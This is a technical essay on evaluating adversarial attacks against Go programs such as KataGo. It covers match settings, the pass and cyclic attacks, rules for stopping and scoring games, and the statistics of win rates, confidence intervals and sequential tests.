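Random move choice doesn't give two victims the same openings, and reusing the same random numbers helps only until the victims choose different moves. Pairing games by opening therefore requires a fixed list of openings, which has two drawbacks. The adversary no longer chooses its first moves, and the attack may depend on them. The victim may also start from a position it would never have entered. Wang and colleagues object to the attack that adds two moves to the board partly because KataGo's network takes the recent moves as an input, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly bad move. Short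 openings from earlier games between the same players would reduce both problems. Bounding exploitability in the full game still requires a match from the empty board, since the adversary might never reach an assigned opening by itself.

### Settings to fix and report

KataGo's example configuration file includes an instruction to check its rules section for komi, handicaps and end-of-game cleanup when running KataGo in a match. An exploitability match requires checking more settings, and each of those below can change the result.

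| Setting | In the KataGo matches | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Tromp-Taylor, with an exception for dead stones in pass-alive areas | The pass attack depends on how the game treats dead stones |
| Komi | 6.5 on 19×19 | Accounts for most wins by scripted attacks |
| Board size | 19×19 | Base-adversary wins only on 12×12 and larger |
| Move temperature | 0.50 early, 0.10 later | Trades variety against quality of play |
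| Move-selection rule | Lower confidence bound | Makes the victim stronger |
| Search threads | 1 in most matches, 10 and 1,024 in the largest searches | More threads weaken a search of fixed size |
| Passing options | Human-friendly passing off | Can end a game at once |

With the *lower confidence bound* rule, KataGo scores each move by its estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. It chooses a move with a value of 0.62 and a margin of 0.01 over one with a value of 0.64 and a margin of 0.05, because 0.61 is higher than 0.59. The rule is on by default in matches and off in training, because Wu found that it slowed self-play training even though it made the finished program stronger.

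An adversary that trains on the default settings therefore practises against a weaker victim than the one it will face in the match. For ViT-adversary, which Tseng's team trained against ViT-victim, the win rate was about 14 points higher in training than in test matches. Because of this gap, the training schedule also moved on too early to a victim with 1,024 visits. After the team brought the victim's settings closer to those of the matches, the adversary's training win rate dropped, and they returned it to a victim with 256 visits. In another run, the training win rate rose but the test results did not improve, and the team made the same correction. A win rate from training games therefore cannot replace one measured in separate matches with the settings fixed in advance.

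A single option that controls passing can decide whether an attack works. One adversary that Tseng's team trained against their hardened KataGo network, *stall-adversary*, begins by passing several times. It won 91% of its games when the network had 512 visits. If it passes on the first move as Black, White could pass too, ending the game on an empty board and winning by komi. But a KataGo option called conservativePass was on, and it stopped the victim from passing. With the option off, the attack no longer works as Black. Assuming the adversary played each colour equally often in the match that gave the 91%, it would then win at most half its games, and the lower bound on the victim's exploitability would drop from 0.41 to zero.

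Turning the option off wouldn't necessarily make the network safer. Tseng and colleagues think an adversary trained with it off would probably have found some other cyclic attack. To measure how much an option matters, an experimenter should therefore test the network against both the existing adversary and one trained after the change.

The description of a match should also include the scoring method. Adam Gleave, one of Wang's co-authors, explained on Reddit as ARGleave that KataGo scored all the games except those of the scripted attacks. A separate script scored these so that the team could test other Go programs on equal terms, and the team checked that the script's scores agreed with KataGo's.

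### The dispute over the pass attack

An early version of Wang's study, which contained only the pass attack, started an argument about rules, much of it in the comments on an online post, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Critics pointed out that in the study's example games, two human players would have removed the adversary's scattered stones as dead, or played on until their status was clear, and KataGo would have won. Some critics added that KataGo had trained under different rules, which did not require it to capture dead stones.

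One of the study's authors replied in the same discussion that the adversary had trained under the rules KataGo was trained on. Those rules contain an exception under which, before scoring, KataGo removes enemy stones from areas that its pass-alive groups enclose. The exception didn't apply in these games because, as Gleave explained on Reddit, KataGo's surrounding stones were not pass-alive. The adversary could have captured them if KataGo had kept passing. The author in the discussion added that KataGo would have lost the example games under every version of area scoring it had supported. Two commenters who had blamed a difference in rules then withdrew the claim.

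KataGo also has an option that makes it pass early to suit human opponents. Some people suspected this had caused the losses, but Wang's team had switched it off. They chose Tromp-Taylor scoring because the rules on the Go server KGS "cannot be automatically evaluated", according to their website, as quoted by a commenter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*.

KataGo was trained for these rules among others, since its training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as input. Wu estimated that the exact combination used in the matches made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% ignoring rule differences that don't affect this attack. Even so, no other combination was more common. One critic argued that positions like the adversary's might have been too rare in training for the network to learn from them. Wang's team similarly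 conjectured that KataGo misjudges these games because they look so unlike its self-play.

The critic also argued that the policy output exists to suggest moves to the search, so its mistakes matter little if a short search corrects them. The match results partly support this. With 8 visits, base-victim lost 15.3% of its games to the pass-adversary when the adversary predicted the victim's replies as if the victim didn't search, and 87.8% when the adversary simulated the victim's search exactly. With 16 visits, it lost only 8% even when the simulation was exact. *Pass attack* puts the limit of the method at around 8 visits. According to a commenter, Wu at first reproduced the bad passes without search but found that even a tiny search stopped them, and he suspected a bug in the code that ran the matches. Wu later confirmed that the vulnerability exists. The adversary's prediction method may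 account for some of the disagreement.

A single stone could decide these games. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, a reader asked why the adversary's corner counted as its territory when it wasn't pass-alive either. Gleave answered that the corner counted because it contained no white stones. If KataGo, playing White, had placed one stone there, even a dead one, neither player would have scored the corner and KataGo would have won by komi.

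Both sides were therefore partly right. The pass-adversary's 99.9% win rate validly measures how exploitable KataGo is without search, under the rules its operators had set. It doesn't show that KataGo would lose a game scored the way people score it. Wang and colleagues also concede that the patch frustrates human opponents, because it makes KataGo play on in decided games.

The cyclic attack settled the larger question because it doesn't depend on the scoring rule. The adversary captures the victim's ring of stones during play, and base-adversary learned to do this against a patched program that couldn't pass early. The Go expert on Wang's team also used the attack by hand on KGS, under ordinary conditions for human play, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available there. One commenter in the online discussion thought the new attack answered the complaint about technicalities.

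Rules can still matter for an attack that wins by normal play. Tseng's team trained another adversary, *gift-adversary*, which won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. It lures the victim into adding a stone to one that the adversary can capture, so that the adversary takes two. The victim then needs to recapture one stone, but the rules forbid this because it would restore an earlier board position, and a dead adversary group comes back to life. Some rule sets forbid a repeated position only if the same player is to move. The recapture would restore the board from three moves earlier, when the other player was to move, so it should be legal under those rules and the trap would fail.

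## When should a game stop, and who wins if it is stopped?

A match yields a win rate only if its games have winners. Most games of Go end naturally with a winner, but some run so long that the experimenter wants to stop them. The experimenter usually does this by limiting the number of moves, letting a losing player resign, or *adjudicating*, which means declaring a winner from the position on the board. All three methods save computing time, but they can also award a game to a player who would have lost if play had continued.

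### How long a game can last

In the matches run by Wang and colleagues, a game ends after two passes in a row, or automatically once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory. The rule against repeating a board position guarantees that every game ends eventually, but a game can last far more than 361 moves, the number of points on the board, because captures free points for new stones.

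A player can prolong a game by fighting over a *ko*, a shape in which each player can capture the single stone that just captured theirs. The rules forbid recapturing at once, because that would restore the previous position. The player must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer. The player then recaptures, and the opponent needs a threat of their own. The fight can go on until one side runs out of threats.

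Under some rule sets, a game can end without a winner. KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, offers a simple ko rule under which a game with three kos at once can end with no result. A match under that rule needs a way to count no-result games, even if the experimenter never stops a game early.

### How gift-adversary learned to stall

Gift-adversary trained for 1,697 GPU-days against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it tricks into giving away two stones. Tseng and colleagues describe a phase of this training in which it dragged out its games.

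By default, KataGo stops a training game after 1,600 moves. Several early games ran that long because the team had applied the pass-alive patch to victims with few visits, and a patched victim has to keep playing when it would otherwise pass. Long games use a lot of computing and fill the training data with endgame positions, so at 170 GPU-days the team cut the limit to 900 moves on a 19×19 board. They scaled the limit by area on smaller boards, to 421 moves on 13×13 and 202 on 9×9.

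At 475 GPU-days, the team noticed that the adversary had learned to reach the new limit in many games by prolonging ko fights. The training code scored a stopped game from the board as it stood, so the adversary could benefit from a lead that would not have lasted. For example, the victim may be able to capture a large group of the adversary's stones but not have done so yet. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts those stones for the adversary while they are on the board, so they still count at the end if a ko fight elsewhere lasts until the limit.

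At 632 GPU-days, the team began counting games that hit the limit as losses for the adversary, with a score of 0. The share of games that hit the limit then fell from 59% to 22%.

The adversary's reward may explain why some stalling remained. In KataGo's training, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, with a smaller adjustment for the score. A player who loses with the opponent controlling the whole board gets about −1.35. The adversary's settings weight the two score terms at 0.30 and 0.05, which would account for the extra 0.35. A stalled game was scored as −1, so an adversary that was losing badly did better by stalling than by playing on.

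At 836 GPU-days, the team lowered the reward for a stalled game to −1.6, which is worse than any ordinary loss. The share of games that hit the limit then fell to 0%. Training continued for another 861 GPU-days with this penalty in place, and the finished adversary won 91% of its games against a victim with 512 visits.

Some of the 59% of games that stalled may have had the right winner, though the team worried that playing on would have reversed others. Even so, a win rate taken from the training games at that stage would have been hard to interpret, because more than half of the results depended on where the limit fell.

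### Limits in training and limits in tests

A move limit in training affects what the adversary learns. By the time of a test match, the adversary has finished learning, so a heavy penalty for stalling won't change how it plays. The limit then affects how the experimenter counts its games, so the test needs its own rule for unfinished ones.

The limits on game length in training and evaluation also need separate checks. According to the project's readme, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Go Attack*, separate scripts run the training and evaluation games. The example training command applies the pass-alive patch to victims with fewer than 100 visits, and this patch lengthens their games. A limit that seems generous in evaluation may therefore cut off many games in training.

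The project's website lists the lengths of some test games against KataGo and Leela Zero. The longest took 778 moves, so all of them would have finished within gift-adversary's training limit of 900, but a limit of 400 would have cut off several.

Scoring an unfinished game from the board can favour either side. This scoring helps an adversary that stalls while temporarily ahead. Base-adversary would usually lose under it, because the victim's ring counts for the victim until it is captured. In the win that the Go expert analysed, the trap closed only at move 189, so KataGo would have won if the experimenters had stopped the game at move 150 and scored the board.

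### Who may resign?

Resigning a hopeless position shortens the game. KataGo estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. With the settings in *gtp_example.cfg*, it resigns when this estimate stays below −0.90 for three turns in a row. Without draws, a winning chance p corresponds to 2p − 1, so the threshold is a 5% chance of winning. The file also has an optional setting that stops KataGo from resigning when it is only a few points behind.

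The adversary's win rate comes out too high if the victim resigns games it would have won, and too low if the adversary makes that mistake. The victim may resign too early against base-adversary, which sometimes traps a ring and then lets it escape. KataGo's estimate can also swing back and forth. In one game shown by Wang and colleagues, it changed sharply several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. Requiring three bad turns in a row makes it less likely that a brief dip ends the game.

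If the adversary resigns a game it would have won, its measured win rate will be too low. Base-adversary appears to be losing for most of the game, so if it used KataGo's estimates and resigned when its chance of winning fell to 5%, it would usually resign long before its attack succeeded. Its own network's estimates are less extreme than KataGo's and change more slowly, but it is still safest not to let the adversary resign.

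AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that mastered Go without human games, faced the same problem in self-play. Its developers disabled resignation in 10% of games and played them to the end to measure how often a player that would have resigned went on to win. They set the resignation threshold automatically to keep such mistakes below 5%.

A resignation threshold calibrated on self-play may fail against an adversary, because the victim's estimates are much less accurate in those games. The same method would work if applied to the match itself: the experimenter would play a random tenth of the games to the end and check whether any resignation would have changed the winner. Wang's team avoided the problem by turning off resignation for both programs when they tested base-adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

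KataGo can also save time by searching less. With the settings in *gtp_example.cfg*, it cuts its search to 40% when it is winning overwhelmingly, to half after the opponent passes once, and to a quarter after two passes. These options should be disabled in controlled matches, according to the file. KataGo usually evaluates its position as overwhelmingly winning for most of a cyclic attack, so a victim with a nominal 4,096 visits would make most of its moves with about 1,640. An adversary that opens by passing, as stall-adversary does, could also reduce the victim's search.

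### Why the victim cannot be the judge

An experimenter could stop a game once a strong program gives one player a near-certain chance of winning, and award that player the win. KataGo is the obvious choice of program in Go, but here it is also the adversary's opponent, and the adversary has learned to exploit mistakes in its evaluations.

Adjudicating a game by the victim's own estimate of its winning chances can give the win to the wrong player. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 250 pass-attack games, KataGo's estimate after its last move was always above 99.5%, so this rule would have awarded KataGo every game and lowered the adversary's win rate from 98.8% to zero.

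The adversary predicted the results of these games far more accurately than KataGo did. Just before the end, it estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly its actual win rate. Its predictions of the final score had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 points, compared with 223 for KataGo.

KataGo predicts its loss to a cyclic attack only late in the game. Wang's team measured the error in its predictions throughout games that base-adversary won against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The error stayed high for most of the game and came close to its level in self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Adjudicating by these predictions any earlier would often give the game to the wrong player.

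One possible safeguard is to stop a game only when both players' networks predict the same winner for several turns. This never happens in the pass attack, so the game would continue to its natural end. In a successful cyclic attack, the predictions would usually match only once the victim had detected the danger, so the rule would save few moves before the capture but could save many afterwards.

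Even a perfect judge would overstate the adversary's win rate by stopping each game at the first winning position. Base-adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against base-victim with a million visits, but in five of those nine it had reached a winning position before letting the victim escape. Stopping the games early would have raised its win rate from 82% to at least 92%. The higher figure describes what an ideal player could have done with the adversary's positions, but a match is supposed to measure how often the adversary itself wins.

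### What happens if unfinished games are dropped?

Leaving unfinished games out of the count changes the win rate if wins and losses differ in length, because the games left out are the long ones. It does avoid having to guess who would have won them, which may make it seem fairer.

The games on the project's website show how large the effect can be, but they are not a random sample. *Transfer*, the page on the matches against other programs, says its games were picked to show the adversary's wins. The games can therefore illustrate the arithmetic but can't provide a win rate for the full matches.

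*Cyclic attack* lists eight games between base-adversary and base-victim at ten million visits. The adversary's six wins took 306 to 384 moves, and its two losses took 440 and 553. Against Leela Zero, the adversary's wins were longer than its losses. Its two wins took 625 and 778 moves, and its six losses took 226 to 335.

Suppose an experimenter stops every game after 400 moves and drops those that haven't finished. In the displayed games against base-victim, this removes both of the adversary's losses and raises its score from the true 75% to 100%, or six wins out of six. In those against Leela Zero, it removes both of the adversary's wins and lowers its score from the true 25% to 0%, or no wins out of six.

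The adversary won eight of the 132 games in the full match against Leela Zero. If the other six wins were as long as the two shown, dropping games at move 400 would have removed all eight wins, and the experimenters would have concluded that the attack doesn't work on Leela Zero.

The match settings probably explain the length of those two wins more than the attack does. The adversary won by 354.5 points as Black and by 367.5 as White. With komi at 6.5, those are exactly the margins for a player who controls all 361 points of the board. Leela Zero could not resign, so it kept playing until it had lost the whole board. When the Go expert used the cyclic attack by hand against Leela Zero with resignation on, the program resigned at move 199. Changing the resignation setting could therefore reverse the direction of the bias.

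### Games that finish first

A similar bias can arise without any move limit if the experimenter calculates the win rate before all the games are over. Suppose an adversary wins half its games, every win takes 350 moves, and every loss takes 500. If 200 games start together and run at the same speed, the first 100 to finish will all be wins. An experimenter who stops at 100 results will record a win rate of 100%.

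Starting a new game whenever one finishes doesn't solve this at first, because the earliest results still come from the shortest games. The proportions even out only later, as long games begin to finish too.

This problem can affect training curricula because the adversary moves to a stronger victim based on its recent win rate, and each move starts a new set of games. Tseng and colleagues ran 128 to 256 games at a time on each machine for most of their training. If wins tend to be shorter than losses, the early results will make the adversary look ready for the next victim too soon.

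One of the team's curricula did advance too soon. They trained continuous-adversary against a series of KataGo networks leading up to December 2023. It had reached a victim with 1,024 visits when they moved it back to one with 256. They found that unrepresentative samples of games had skewed the program's estimates of its win rate. The order in which games finished may have made the samples unrepresentative, but there are other possible causes.

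Changing the threshold wouldn't remove such a bias. The program could instead wait until every game in a fixed batch has finished before calculating the win rate.

### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy is to play every game to its natural end, with resignation and adjudication off, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's evaluation of an unfinished position. The drawback is the computing time, which is greatest when the victim searches most. In the 553-move loss, the victim made about 276 moves at ten million visits each, which would take over eleven days on good home hardware. An experimenter has a strong incentive to stop such a game early.

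If some games have to stop early, the experimenter can report them as a separate outcome. "Six wins, no losses and two unfinished" is more informative than "six wins out of six", and it lets readers apply their own rule to the unfinished games.

Those counts also give bounds on the adversary's win rate. It is lowest if every unfinished game counts as a loss for the adversary, and highest if every one counts as a win. The table shows these bounds for three sets of displayed games, with a limit of 400 moves. The games at 4,096 visits were against the patched base-victim.

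| Victim | Adversary's wins, all games | Unfinished games dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched base-victim, 4,096 visits | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 60% to 90% |
| Base-victim, 10 million visits | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 75% to 100% |
| Leela Zero | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0% to 25% |

The bounds always contain the true score for these games, and the distance between them equals the share of unfinished games. The bounds cover only the uncertainty from stopping games early. The additional uncertainty from playing a limited number of games needs a confidence interval.

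Only the lower win rate, which counts every unfinished game as a loss for the adversary, gives a lower bound on exploitability. If that rate is 75%, the bound is 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

The lower figure is less suitable for comparing two victims. A program that prolongs its games will have more unfinished ones, and if these all count against the adversary, the program will look safer than it is. The patched KataGo, for example, often has to play on where the original would pass. A comparison should therefore give both bounds for each victim. If the two ranges overlap, the finished games cannot show which program lost more often.

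With a fixed list of games, the experimenter decides before the match how many games to play, and with which colours and openings, and then accounts for every game on the list. This prevents the experimenter from stopping when the first results look good, or from leaving out games that crash or run out of time. An unfinished game still has no winner, so a match with a move limit also needs the bounds.

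If a game crashes, the experimenter can restart it from the last recorded position. Replacing it with a new game would again favour short games, because a long game has more time to crash.

### What game length can reveal

Game length is easy to record and can reveal problems with a match. If many games end at exactly the move limit, one player may be stalling, as gift-adversary was. If games in a test are much shorter than in training, the settings for passing or resignation may differ. Reporting the lengths of wins and losses separately shows whether a move limit would distort the result.

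Game length is a poor guide to how well an adversary plays. The base-adversary lost to a novice, Tony Wang, in games of 194 and 253 moves, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. The pass-adversary's games against him lasted longer, at 428 and 473 moves, but it lost by much larger margins.

Game length also doesn't show how deeply an attack is hidden. Base-adversary's displayed wins averaged 397 moves against the patched victim at 4,096 visits and 348 against base-victim at ten million visits. The patched victim can't pass early, so its games tend to continue long after the capture has decided them. The difference in length therefore isn't good evidence that the attack worked faster against the stronger search.

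Wang and colleagues used a more informative measure, which they call *moves-to-capture*. A Go expert finds the last point at which the victim could still have won and counts the moves from there until the adversary can capture the ring. The expert assumes the fastest capture but includes any delaying moves the victim actually played. The count leaves out the opening and everything after the capture, and doesn't depend on whether the victim resigns.

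The team compared 25 wins by an earlier version of base-adversary against a victim with 1,600 visits and 25 wins by the finished version against one with ten million. The average moves-to-capture was 6.4 in the first group and 8.4 in the second. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014), and it is consistent with the traps getting longer during base-adversary's training. But both the adversary and the victim's search changed between the groups, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

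The measure requires an expert to judge each position, and it applies only to games that the adversary wins by a capture. It is also hard to apply to some games, and the team replaced one in their sample because it contained an abnormal and very complicated triple ko. Replacing such games is reasonable when describing a typical trap, but a win rate has to include them, however long or strange they are.

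## How many games are needed?

Even when every game runs to its natural end, luck makes an adversary's share of wins in a match differ from its true win rate. The number of games needed depends on the question. Fifty games can show that an adversary beats a victim more often than not, but telling apart two victims that lose at similar rates can take hundreds.

### The binomial model

Suppose the adversary has the same probability p of winning every game, and no game affects another. The number of wins in n games then follows the *binomial distribution*. The probability of exactly k wins is

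C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games are the wins. The observed win rate varies around p with a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true win rate is 72%, the standard error of the measured win rate is 6.3 percentage points for 50 games and 1.4 points for 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

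The experimenter uses the number of wins to estimate p. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the results by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of matches, usually 95%. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues use *Clopper-Pearson* intervals. For 41 wins in 50 games, the interval starts at 69%, because an adversary with that true win rate would have a 2.5% chance of winning 41 games or more. It ends at 91%, because an adversary with that true win rate would have a 2.5% chance of winning 41 or fewer.

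A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This fails when the adversary wins all its games or none, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero and the interval has zero width. Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid this problem by using exact binomial probabilities. They tend to be slightly wider than necessary, so they capture the true win rate in at least 95% of matches.

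The table shows these intervals for seven results that Wang and colleagues report. The May 2023 network is a later version of KataGo that was trained on cyclic positions. The retrained adversary is base-adversary after further training against such networks.

| Match | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base-adversary against patched base-victim, 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 94% to 97% |
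| Base-adversary against base-victim, 1 million visits | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69% to 91% |
| Base-adversary against base-victim, 10 million visits | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58% to 84% |
| Retrained adversary against May 2023 network, 4,096 visits | 188 of 400 (47%) | 42% to 52% |
| Retrained adversary against May 2023 network, 100,000 visits | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 7% to 33% |
| Base-adversary against May 2023 network, 32 visits | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
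| ELF OpenGo against professionals | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

A cautious lower bound on exploitability uses the lower end of the interval. At ten million visits this is 58%, which gives a bound of 0.08, while the observed win rate of 72% gives 0.22. Still, 50 games are enough to show that base-victim usually loses at this setting. If the two players were equally likely to win, base-adversary would win 36 or more of the 50 games in only about one match in 800.

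Very small matches show almost nothing about a program's win rate. Tseng's team arranged three games between their transformer program and professional players, and the program won two. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 9% to 99%.

### What no wins in 50 games can show

An adversary that wins none of its games may still have a true win rate above zero. If its win rate is p, it wins none of n games with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n games without a win, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true win rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

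For 50 games, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 7% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows 5% at one end. To lower the limit to 1%, the adversary would have to lose 300 games in a row.

Base-adversary won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against the May 2023 network without search, and none of 50 when the network had 32 visits. An adversary with a true win rate of 5.8% would lose 50 games in a row about one time in 20. The 50 games are therefore some evidence that the search helped, but they can't show that it reduced the win rate to zero.

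The same reasoning applies to a perfect record, such as ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against professionals. The rule of three puts the program's win rate above 85%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 83%. To estimate KataGo's strength, Wang's team assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, and they acknowledge that 20 games don't fully justify this. The Clopper-Pearson interval would start at 90% after about 35 straight wins.

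### Did ten million visits help?

Base-adversary won 82% of its games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Each match had 50 games, so the apparent decline is a difference of only five wins.

*Fisher's exact test* measures how easily such a difference could arise by chance. If the adversary's 77 wins in 100 games were distributed at random across the two matches, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 36 would occur about 34% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference established.

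The two matches don't show that the extra search made no difference, either. The 95% interval for the change in win rate runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 6, so the data are consistent with a large benefit from the extra search, no benefit, or a slight harm.

An experimenter can work out in advance how many games would settle the question. The calculation requires a choice of *power*, the probability that the match will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of games needed against each victim is approximately

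n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With win rates of 82% and 72%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.2016) / 0.01 ≈ 274

If the true win rates were 82% and 72%, an experiment with 50 games a side would have only about a 22% chance (its power) of detecting the difference.

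Smaller differences need far more games, because halving the gap between the win rates roughly quadruples the number required. Telling 82% from 77% would take about 1,020 games a side.

Larger differences are easy to detect. Base-adversary's 97.3% win rate over 1,000 games at 4,096 visits has an interval of 96% to 98%. The interval at a million visits is 69% to 91%, which is entirely lower, so chance can't plausibly explain the fall.

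### Why the most expensive matches are the smallest

A game at ten million visits per move takes about as much search as ten games at a million visits, or 2,400 games at 4,096. Playing 274 games of 350 moves at ten million visits would take one good home machine more than five years.

The number of games tends to fall as the victim's search budget rises. Wang's team played 1,000 games against base-victim at 4,096 visits, but only 50 each at one million and ten million. Against the May 2023 network, they played 400 games at 4,096 visits and 40 at 100,000. The results are therefore least precise at the largest budgets, which are the ones that test whether heavy search can protect a program.

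When games at one setting take ten times as much search as games at the other, playing more games at the lower setting gives the same power as an even split with less total search. If the win rates are 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, about 544 games at a million and 201 at ten million would give the same power as 274 of each, with 15% less search. Extra games at a million visits have a limited benefit, because even if the experimenter knew that win rate exactly, the match at ten million would still need about 158 games.

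A small match can be enough to show that an attack still works. At ten million visits, for example, the attack won 36 of 50 games. But 50 games are far too few to measure how quickly the attack weakens as search increases.

### Comparing two victims from the same openings

Suppose an adversary plays one game against victim A and one against victim B from each of 200 openings, always with the same colour from a given opening. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

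| | Adversary beats B | Adversary loses to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary beats A** | 80 openings | 30 openings |
| **Adversary loses to A** | 14 openings | 76 openings |

The adversary beats A from 110 openings (55%) and B from 94 (47%). If we ignore the pairing and compare these as two separate sets of 200 games, the p-value is about 0.11, and the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

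*McNemar's test* uses the pairing. It ignores the 80 openings from which the adversary beats both victims and the 76 from which it beats neither, because they don't show which victim is easier to beat. If the victims were equally exploitable, the adversary would be as likely to beat only A as only B in each of the other 44, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would have a probability of about 0.02. Analyzed this way, the same games give fairly strong evidence that A is easier to beat.

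Pairing helps here because the opening strongly affects the result. If the two victims' results were independent, the adversary would have beaten exactly one of them from about 101 openings instead of 44. Without pairing, the experimenter would need about 465 games against each victim to measure the difference as precisely.

Pairing would gain almost nothing if the opening didn't affect the results, but it would also do little harm, so there is seldom a reason to ignore it.

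McNemar's test needs one result per victim from each opening. But in a balanced match the adversary plays each opening with both colours, so it can score 0, 1 or 2 wins against each victim. The experimenter can then subtract one victim's score from the other's for each opening and test whether the average difference is zero, treating the 200 openings as the sample rather than the 800 games.

### Scoring games in pairs

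Chess-engine testers face a similar problem but need more games, because they have to detect very small differences in strength. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on Fishtest, which spreads the games over many volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the statistics.

The basic unit is the colour-swapped pair. Each game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so a pair has five possible scores:

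| Results of the pair | Points out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 |
| A loss and a draw | ½ |
| Two draws, or a win and a loss | 1 |
| A win and a draw | 1½ |
| Two wins | 2 |

The system uses the *pentanomial* model, which counts how often each of the five possible scores for a pair occurs and calculates the uncertainty from those counts. The older *trinomial* model counts wins, draws and losses as if all the games were independent. But swapping colours largely cancels an opening's bias, so a pair's total score varies less than the trinomial model predicts, and a test that accounts for this needs substantially fewer games. Stockfish also uses the difference between the two models' predictions to estimate how unbalanced the openings are.

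Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so a pair of games has only three possible scores. Suppose an adversary plays 100 pairs, winning both games in 20, one game in 70 and neither in 10. It has won 110 of 200 games, or 55%. Treating the games as independent gives a margin of error of ±6.9 percentage points, while calculating it from the pair scores gives ±5.3.

The formula for independent games can also understate the margin of error, because some openings may suit the attack whichever colour the adversary plays. Suppose the adversary wins both games in 45 pairs, one game in 20 and neither in 35. The win rate is again 55%, but the margin of error is now 8.7 points. Calculating the margin from the pairs gives the right answer in both cases.

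Game-pair results are also easy to report. When the Stockfish team announced version 15.1, they said it would win twice as many game pairs as it lost against version 15.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

With a fixed number of games, the experimenter has to keep playing even if the answer is obvious early. In a *sequential test*, the experimenter checks after every result whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. Chess testers use a version called the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT.

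The experimenter first chooses two hypotheses, such as a true win rate of 50% and one of 60%. After each game, the test updates the *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far:

LLR = wins × ln(0.60 / 0.50) + losses × ln(0.40 / 0.50)

A win adds 0.182 to the total, and a loss subtracts 0.223. If the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops when the total reaches +2.94, in favour of a 60% win rate, or −2.94, in favour of 50%. The file *SPRT.cpp* in the Go program Leela Zero applies the same rule with an extra term for draws.

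This test needs about 130 games on average if either hypothesis is exactly right, compared with 265 for a fixed-size match with the same error risks. If the true win rate is 72%, it needs only about 43. The average is highest, at about 213 games, when the true win rate is near 55%, halfway between the hypotheses, and a single test can run much longer. In base-adversary's match at ten million visits, 36 wins and 14 losses give a total of 3.44, so this test would have stopped by the fiftieth game.

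In real tests, some quantities are unknown, such as how often each of the five pair scores occurs. Stockfish uses a generalized version, the GSPRT, which replaces unknown quantities with the values that best fit the results under each hypothesis. Fishtest also uses *normalized Elo* for its hypotheses, which measures the difference in strength while accounting for how much results vary by chance. The expected length of a test then depends only on the chosen hypotheses, whatever the openings or the share of draws.

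Sequential tests are better for making decisions than for measuring strength. A test between win rates of 50% and 60% shows which is nearer the truth, but the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* warns that it does not give the exact difference in strength. The win rate when the test stops is also biased, because a lucky run makes the test stop early. Fishtest uses a special formula to estimate Elo from a finished test. An experimenter who wants a lower bound on exploitability can use a similar formula or play a fixed number of new games after the test.

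The same guide describes *non-regression* tests, which check that a change hasn't made a program noticeably weaker. For strong chess engines, these tests usually compare two hypotheses, a loss of 5 Elo points and no loss. Defences against adversaries need a similar check because they can make a program worse at ordinary play. The patched base-victim won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, without search. The interval for its win rate is 42% to 49%, so the patch almost certainly weakened it. The estimated loss is about 31 Elo points, which is small compared with the gap between KataGo and human players, but the patch would probably fail a chess-engine test.

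To save computing time, Fishtest users normally test a change in fast games before slow ones, as *Creating my first test* describes for new neural networks. An experimenter could likewise try an adversary against a victim with few visits before running a match against one with many. An adversary that succeeds in the first match may still fail in the second, though. Stall-adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

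### When the games are too alike

The binomial formulas assume that each game provides new information. If a match repeats a few openings many times, games from the same opening will tend to have the same result, and the formulas will overstate the precision.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent games that would give the same precision. For groups of m games, it is approximately

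n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

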